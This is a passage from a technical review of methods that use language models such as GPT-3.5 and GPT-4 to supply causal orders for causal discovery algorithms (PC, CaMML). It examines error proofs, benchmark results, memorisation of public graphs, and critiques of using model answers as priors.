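The saving comes from the choice of model. Their pairwise estimate uses GPT-4 for every question, while the triplet estimate uses the cheaper GPT-3.5 for almost everything and GPT-4 only for ties. Asking GPT-4 about every triplet would cost nearly \$19,000 at the pairwise estimate's price per question. The \$55 figure therefore supports using a cheap model for most questions and an expensive one for ties, which an analyst could also do with pairs. For large graphs, they suggest asking about each pair with only a fixed number of third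 variables, so that the number of questions grows with the square of the number of variables instead of the cube.

### Does forbidding loops reduce errors?

Vashishtha and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for triplets, using the idea of an ε-expert from *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts* (Long, Piche and colleagues, 2023). That paper considered experts who sometimes give the wrong direction, and proposed correcting their answers with consistency requirements such as the absence of loops.

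An ε-expert answers a question about two variables wrongly with probability ε, and is equally likely to choose either wrong option. In the argument, the expert answers about A and C, then B and C, then A and B. If the first two answers form a path, the expert cannot choose the answer that would close it into a loop, so it chooses between the other two in proportion to their original probabilities. According to Proposition 4.1, the average error on the last pair over the 25 possible loop-free graphs of three variables is then always less than ε.

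The rule can help. Suppose the truth is Smoker → Cancer → X-ray, and the expert has correctly drawn both arrows before being asked about Smoker and X-ray. The rule excludes an arrow from X-ray to Smoker, which was one of the two wrong options, so the chance of error falls from ε to ε/(2 − ε), which is about half of ε.

The rule can also do harm. Suppose the last question is about Smoker and Cancer instead, and the expert has correctly drawn Cancer → X-ray but wrongly added X-ray → Smoker. The rule now excludes the right answer, Smoker → Cancer, so the expert is certain to be wrong.

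To show that the benefit is larger, the proof adds up the cases and arrives at this error probability:

$$\frac{\varepsilon(3\varepsilon^2 - 30\varepsilon + 52)}{25(4 - 2\varepsilon)}$$

This can't be right, because it gives 0.5 when ε = 1, and an expert who is always wrong must have an error of 1. The mistake is in the cases where the loop rule doesn't apply. There are nine possible arrangements of the first two pairs, and each can be completed in two or three ways, which makes 25 graphs. The proof counts the ordinary error ε once per arrangement when it should count it once per graph. Recounting all 25 graphs under the same assumptions gives a different formula, which is not in the paper:

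$$\frac{\varepsilon(108 - 74\varepsilon + 21\varepsilon^2 - 5\varepsilon^3)}{50(2 - \varepsilon)}$$

This equals 1 at ε = 1, as it should. At ε = 0.1 it gives an error of 0.106, slightly worse than the 0.1 from asking about the pair alone, whereas the printed formula gives 0.052. The error stays above ε until ε reaches about 0.62, so the proposition is false for any expert who is right more than half the time.

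When ε is small, the rule usually excludes a wrong option in four of the 25 graphs, reducing the error in each by about ε/2. In eight others, one particular earlier mistake, with a probability of about ε/2, guarantees that the last answer is wrong. The harm outweighs the benefit, and the overall error is about 1.08ε.

A different procedure does reduce errors. If the expert answers all three questions independently and starts again whenever the answers form a loop, the average error at ε = 0.1 falls to about 0.094. The error falls for every graph when ε is below 1/3, because the true graph has no loops, so at least a third of the answers discarded with each loop are wrong. A language model that writes out a whole three-variable graph might behave more like this than like the expert in the proof, but even then the gain would be small.

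Neither calculation includes the vote, which could matter much more. If a model were right 70% of the time and its 18 answers about a pair were independent, the correct option would win an outright majority about 94% of the time. But the answers all come from the same model, so they may not be independent. If the model is wrong about a pair for the same reason in every triplet, the vote repeats the error. Phi-3's 17 reversed arrows on Child suggest that this can happen.

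### Keeping more than one order

Baldo, Ferreira and Assaad (2026), in *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases*, agree that it is better to ask for an order than a graph, but they go back to asking about pairs of variables. They ask the model whether one variable causes another, using several equivalent wordings, and then do the same for the reverse direction. The share of "yes" answers is the consistency score for that direction. The arrow points in the direction with the higher score, and the link stays undirected if the scores are equal.

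Loops can still appear, and Sharma and his coauthors offer two ways to handle them. The cautious one removes the direction from every arrow in a loop, then restores only the directions needed to avoid new loops. An analyst can then estimate a treatment's effect by adjustment only if all of the treatment's links have a direction. This condition failed in most of their tests.

The other way is to break loops by reversing the arrows whose reversal lowers consistency with the model's scores the least. In an example with invented scores, Smoker → Cancer gets 1.0 and its reverse 0.1, Cancer → X-ray gets 0.9 and its reverse 0.3, and X-ray → Smoker gets 0.3 and its reverse 0.2. Reversing the last arrow breaks the loop, lowers consistency by only 0.1, and gives the correct order. If several repairs tie for the smallest loss, the method returns all the resulting orders, so the analyst may get several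 effect estimates. Every order includes every variable, so a low divergence can't come from leaving variables out. Finding the repair with the smallest loss is computationally hard for large networks, although approximate methods exist.

Baldo and colleagues compared this method with several data-driven algorithms and their own implementation of the triplet method on 12 networks. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. Their method had the lowest divergence on seven networks when the algorithms had data from linear relationships, and on eight when the relationships were non-linear. On a network about supermarkets and body weight, its average divergence was 1.56, compared with 5.0 for triplets.

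A better order did not always lead to better effect estimates. On the supermarket network, the average error in the estimated effects was 0.46 with their method and 0.30 with triplets, though both figures varied widely between runs. Triplets also had the smaller error on Sachs, a network of protein signals in cells (0.04 against 0.11). A consistency score measures only how often a model repeats an answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question gets a perfect score. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the correct order is among those they return.

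## Combining the order with data, and testing it on newer graphs

Measurements of the variables can sometimes expose a mistake that the model makes every time, which repeating the question can't do. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore pass the model's order to a causal discovery algorithm, either PC or CaMML, and take a new order from the result.

### Directing the links that PC leaves open

With PC, the model's order comes in only after the algorithm has analysed the data:

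1. PC runs as usual and leaves some links undirected.
2. For each undirected link, the analyst draws an arrow from the variable that comes earlier in the model's order to the later one.
3. If either variable is missing from the order, a stronger expert chooses the direction.
4. The analyst reads a new order off the finished graph.

In the Cancer network without Smoker, PC leaves all three links undirected. A correct order turns them into Pollution → Cancer, Cancer → X-ray and Cancer → Dyspnoea. If the model also output a direct arrow from Pollution to Dyspnoea, the graph would not change, because PC has already deleted that link. A wrong answer about a link that PC has already directed would not change the graph either.

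If the order gives the wrong direction for an undirected link, the resulting graph will contain that error. For example, if the order is "Pollution, X-ray, Cancer, Dyspnoea", the analyst draws both Pollution → Cancer and X-ray → Cancer, which implies that Pollution and X-ray are unrelated. They are related in the data, so this mistake is detectable, but the published algorithm doesn't check for it. An older procedure by Christopher Meek, which Vashishtha and colleagues call similar, does. Once Pollution → Cancer is in place, Meek's rules force Cancer → X-ray. Neither procedure could detect the error in the order "X-ray, Cancer, Pollution, Dyspnoea", because the resulting graph fits the data as well as the true one.

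PC's own mistakes also survive. The order can't restore a link that PC wrongly deleted or reverse an arrow that PC drew.

### Using the order as a prior in CaMML

CaMML receives the model's answers as levels before it starts searching. Variables without causes are on level 0, and every other variable's level is the length of the longest path to it from level 0. Pollution and Smoker are therefore on level 0, Cancer is on level 1, and X-ray and Dyspnoea are on level 2. If the answers contain a loop, all the variables in it go on the lowest level that any of them had, so the prior no longer ranks them against each other. The analyst sets a probability that controls how strongly the levels influence the search.

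Evidence from the data grows with the sample while the prior stays the same, so enough data can outweigh a wrong order. GPT-3.5's triplet answers got one arrow of the Cancer network wrong, but CaMML still reached a divergence of 0 using the model's order and 10,000 samples. When several graphs fit the data equally well, though, only the prior distinguishes them, so any mistake in it remains.

An isolated node has no arrows, and therefore no cause in the graph, so the definition puts it on level 0, possibly ahead of its true causes. The published algorithm makes no exception for isolated nodes, which weakens the argument that they are safer than a wrong order.

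### Does the model's order help?

Vashishtha and colleagues tested both combinations on simulated data from seven networks. The table shows the divergence without the model's order and then with it, averaged over three runs.

| Network | PC, 250 samples | PC, 10,000 | CaMML, 250 samples | CaMML, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 0.16 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 2.00 → 0.00 | 0.40 → 0.00 |
| Cancer | 0.00 → 0.00 | 2.00 → 2.00 | 2.00 → 0.00 | 0.60 → 0.00 |
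| Survey | 0.50 → 0.00 | 2.00 → 2.00 | 3.33 → 3.33 | 3.60 → 1.83 |
| Asia | 2.00 → 1.00 | 1.50 → 0.00 | 1.85 → 0.97 | 1.40 → 0.34 |
| Modified Asia | 1.50 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.71 | 2.00 → 0.00 |
| Child | 5.75 → 4.00 | 6.00 → 5.00 | 3.00 → 3.53 | 2.80 → 1.00 |
| Nerve pain | 4.00 → 3.00 | 10.00 → 10.00 | 10.40 → 5.00 | 3.00 → 1.00 |

They write that the order improves divergence "consistently", but "usually" would be more accurate. Across 56 comparisons, including those with 500 and 5,000 samples, the order lowered the divergence in 37, made no difference in 13 and raised it in six. The largest increase was from 5.32 to 7.49, for CaMML on the nerve-pain network with 500 samples.

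They also say the order helps more when data are scarce. This is true of PC, whose average improvement was 0.70 at 250 samples and 0.50 at 10,000. But CaMML's average improvement was larger with more data, rising from 1.29 to 1.38, or from 0.61 to 1.27 without the nerve-pain network.

The Child result at 10,000 samples is the best evidence for combining the two sources. GPT-3.5's order and the combined order both had a divergence of 1, but GPT-3.5's left out ten of the 20 variables, while the combined order included them all. On the nerve-pain network, the model's order had a divergence of 3 with 13 variables missing, and the combined order had a divergence of 1 with none missing.

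Combining a good order with data can also introduce errors. GPT-3.5's triplet order for Survey was perfect, but CaMML's results with that order contradicted an average of 1.83 of the network's six arrows at 10,000 samples. With the human annotators' order, CaMML made no errors on Survey at any sample size. On modified Asia, however, the human order raised CaMML's divergence from 2.00 to 3.00 at 10,000 samples.

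### Why a correct order does not rescue PC

In an appendix, Vashishtha and colleagues gave PC the true order of the Child network instead of the language model's. The divergence was 5 with 250 samples, 6 with 1,000 and 9 with 10,000, exactly the same as with the model's order, so a better language model would not have helped here. PC alone had divergences of 6.50, 8.43 and 9.75. The main results give lower figures for the same network and sample sizes, so the two sets of runs aren't directly comparable.

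The method started with a perfect order and returned one that contradicted nine of the 25 arrows. This can happen because step 4 discards the expert's order and derives a new one from PC's graph. Some of the arrows in that graph may point the wrong way, and where PC has deleted a true link, the new order may place the two variables in either order. An analyst who trusts the expert's order could reverse any of PC's arrows that contradict it, or use it unchanged to choose the adjustment set.

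Structural Hamming distance shows a similar limit. On the nerve-pain network with 5,000 samples, the model's order reduced PC's distance only from 55 to 53. The true graph has 25 arrows, so at least 28 of the 53 remaining errors were extra arrows, which the order can't remove.

### Errors in the estimated effects

Vashishtha and colleagues then used linear regression to estimate one effect in each of five networks, adjusting for every variable that comes before the treatment. The table gives the average error for each effect, using the paper's labels.

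| Network | Treatment and outcome, as labelled | PC | PC with order | CaMML | CaMML with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | John's call, alarm | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Cancer | breathlessness, cancer | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Survey | transport, education | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Asia | smoking, breathlessness | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Child | lung condition, lower-body oxygen | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

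They call the improvement "unanimous". That is true for CaMML, although its errors were already small. With PC, the order improved one estimate, left three unchanged and made one worse.

The first three labels look reversed, since an alarm prompts John to call. The errors support this reading. In the Earthquake network, John calls 90% of the time when the alarm sounds and 5% of the time when it doesn't, a difference of 0.85. SCORE, another discovery algorithm in the comparison, had an error of exactly 0.85 when estimating the alarm's effect on John's call, which is the error that would result from reporting no effect.

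### Had the models already seen the graphs?

All seven networks were public before GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained. Vashishtha and colleagues accept that memorisation may have affected some results and point to the less popular nerve-pain network as a check. They also tested the models on two 11-variable graphs about Covid-19 and Alzheimer's disease, which experts published after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-3.5's triplet order contradicted none of the 20 arrows in the Covid-19 graph and four of the 19 in the Alzheimer's graph. The paper lists no data for either graph, so these results test the order but not its combination with data. (One appendix table does report PC results for both graphs with 10,000 samples, but there the prior was a full graph from the breadth-first method.)

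Sharma and Vashishtha examined memorisation directly in a later position paper with four co-authors, *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti et al., 2025). They gave GPT-4 the name of a network and part of its contents, then asked for the rest. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of proposed items that are correct with the share of true items found, and has a maximum of 1.

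Given the variables but no arrows, GPT-4 scored 1.00 on Asia, Cancer and Earthquake, and 0.44 on Child. A high score is weak evidence of memorisation for a network like Cancer, because anyone who knows the subject could draw most of its arrows. GPT-4 also named all 20 variables of Child from the network's name alone, which is stronger evidence because it could hardly have worked them out by reasoning.

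On the newer graphs, GPT-4 scored 0.00 when it had to supply the arrows. But on one of them, the Alzheimer's graph, it scored 0.56 when it was asked about the variables using the breadth-first method. The zeros may therefore be partly due to a prompt that relied on an unfamiliar dataset name.

A model may also fail to use a graph it has memorised, as GPT-4's many extra arrows on the Child network suggest. The pairwise questions in that test didn't name the network.

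Studies from 2026 mostly suggest that the small, famous networks are the main problem:

- *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano listed the Asia network almost perfectly. For the 27-variable Property network, it got only two variable names right, and for the Alarm network it returned an empty list.
- *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested open-weight models on six published graphs, and its audit found signs of familiarity only with modified Asia.
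- *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) disguised the variable names and found that the gains from combining a model with data were not associated with how recognisable a network was. A language model supplied the recognisability scores, however.

Researchers still use the old networks. *CauScientist* (2026) uses Cancer, Asia, Child and Alarm, while *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) adds the Alzheimer's graph to Asia and Child because of concerns about memorisation.

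### Four newer graphs

Srivastava and colleagues collected four graphs from recent scientific papers: the Alzheimer's graph, a small and a large Covid-19 graph, and one about bus delays in Sweden. They used a version of GPT-4 with a 2021 training cutoff, and they simulated data where none were available. The table shows F1 scores on data with non-linear relationships. GPT-4 used the breadth-first method, and PC used a standard linear independence test.

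| Graph | Variables | PC alone | GPT-4 alone | PC with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, respiratory | 11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Covid-19, complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

GPT-4 alone had scored 0.93 on Asia, so it did considerably worse on the new graphs. Memorisation probably explains only part of the difference, because the new graphs are also harder. The five experts who built the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version keeps every arrow that at least two of them drew. Every method failed on the largest graph.

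The combination scored highest on all four graphs. Its score on the Alzheimer's graph rose to 0.73 with an independence test suited to non-linear relationships, while the paper's introduction gives 0.67. Its advantage was smaller when the relationships were linear. For example, PC with the non-linear test scored 0.72 on the bus graph both with and without GPT-4.

This combination uses a full graph from GPT-4 instead of a causal order. PC must keep every link in that graph, even between variables that are independent in the data. It therefore can't use the data to remove GPT-4's extra arrows, the kind of mistake that asking for an order was meant to prevent. On the small Covid-19 graph, 90% of GPT-4's proposed arrows were correct, compared with 64% for the combination.

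The same graph also indirectly supports the idea that models are most useful for finding direction. GPT-4 alone found nine of the 20 true arrows, PC alone found one, and the combination found 16. At least six of the 16 were arrows that neither method found alone. PC had probably found these links but couldn't direct them correctly until GPT-4's arrows fixed the directions of nearby links. Giving PC only GPT-4's order would have tested this directly.

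Srivastava and colleagues also tried using the data to remove doubtful arrows afterwards. Removing half the arrows reduced the F1 score on the small Covid-19 graph from 0.71 to 0.31. But they describe removing the arrows with the smallest p-values, the ones the data support most strongly. If that description is correct, the result doesn't show that data are useless for finding the model's extra arrows.

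Current models are much stronger than the GPT-4 version used in these tests, but they may have seen all four graphs in training. Srivastava and colleagues recommend building new benchmarks from each year's research papers.

### Should a model decide any part of the graph?

In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model should not be used to decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points. They accept using one to speed up the search for a graph, provided that the final choice is based on a statistical score or test. They list the causal-order paper among the methods that use a model's answers as a prior.

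Part of their case concerns tasks that Sharma's method doesn't give to language models. They found that models recognised causes in written passages less reliably when the effect came first or when irrelevant text separated it from the cause. In another test, models did little better than chance at finding correlations in tables of precise numbers. Sharma's method uses no such passages, and it analyses the numbers with PC or CaMML.

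Wu and colleagues' objections to priors are more relevant. They tested GPT-4 on 14 public networks with a scoring method that can reject a model's claims when they conflict with the data, but the method rejected few of the wrong claims. CaMML's results on Cancer and modified Asia partly answer this, because the combined order became correct with enough data even though the language model's order contained a mistake. Wu and colleagues also object that adding a prior to a data score mixes incompatible scales. This is less of a problem for CaMML, because a probability converts directly into a message length, but the analyst still has to choose that probability without knowing how often the language model is right.

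They also argue that using a model to direct the links PC leaves undirected means trusting the model completely on those links. This is largely true of Sharma's method, but the data often can't determine these directions, so the alternatives are to ask another expert or leave the links undirected.

Their own proposal doesn't fully avoid the problem. They let the model exclude unlikely pairs of variables before the search begins, which can amount to ruling out a link. If the model suggests where the search starts, it can also influence which graph the search returns when several score equally well. They too tested their proposal on public networks, so memorisation could have inflated their results.

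Wu and colleagues warn that prompts can reveal the answers, and this applies to one of Sharma's tests. The worked examples in the step-by-step pairwise prompt state that smoking causes cancer and that cancer causes a positive X-ray. Vashishtha and colleagues left the Cancer network out of that test for this reason, but kept Asia, which contains the same causal relationships. The triplet prompt also uses worked examples from the same setup. This could have improved the results on the small lung disease networks, but is unlikely to explain those on Child or nerve pain.

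Another safeguard is to check the finished graph against data. The introduction to *Agents, Causal AI & The Future of DoWhy*, a March 2025 Causal Bandits Podcast interview with Sharma, mentions new DoWhy methods for validating causal models. A common check is whether the independences that a graph implies hold in the data. An order alone can't fail this check, because it allows an arrow between every pair of variables and so implies no independences. The check becomes possible only after PC, CaMML or an expert has ruled out some links.
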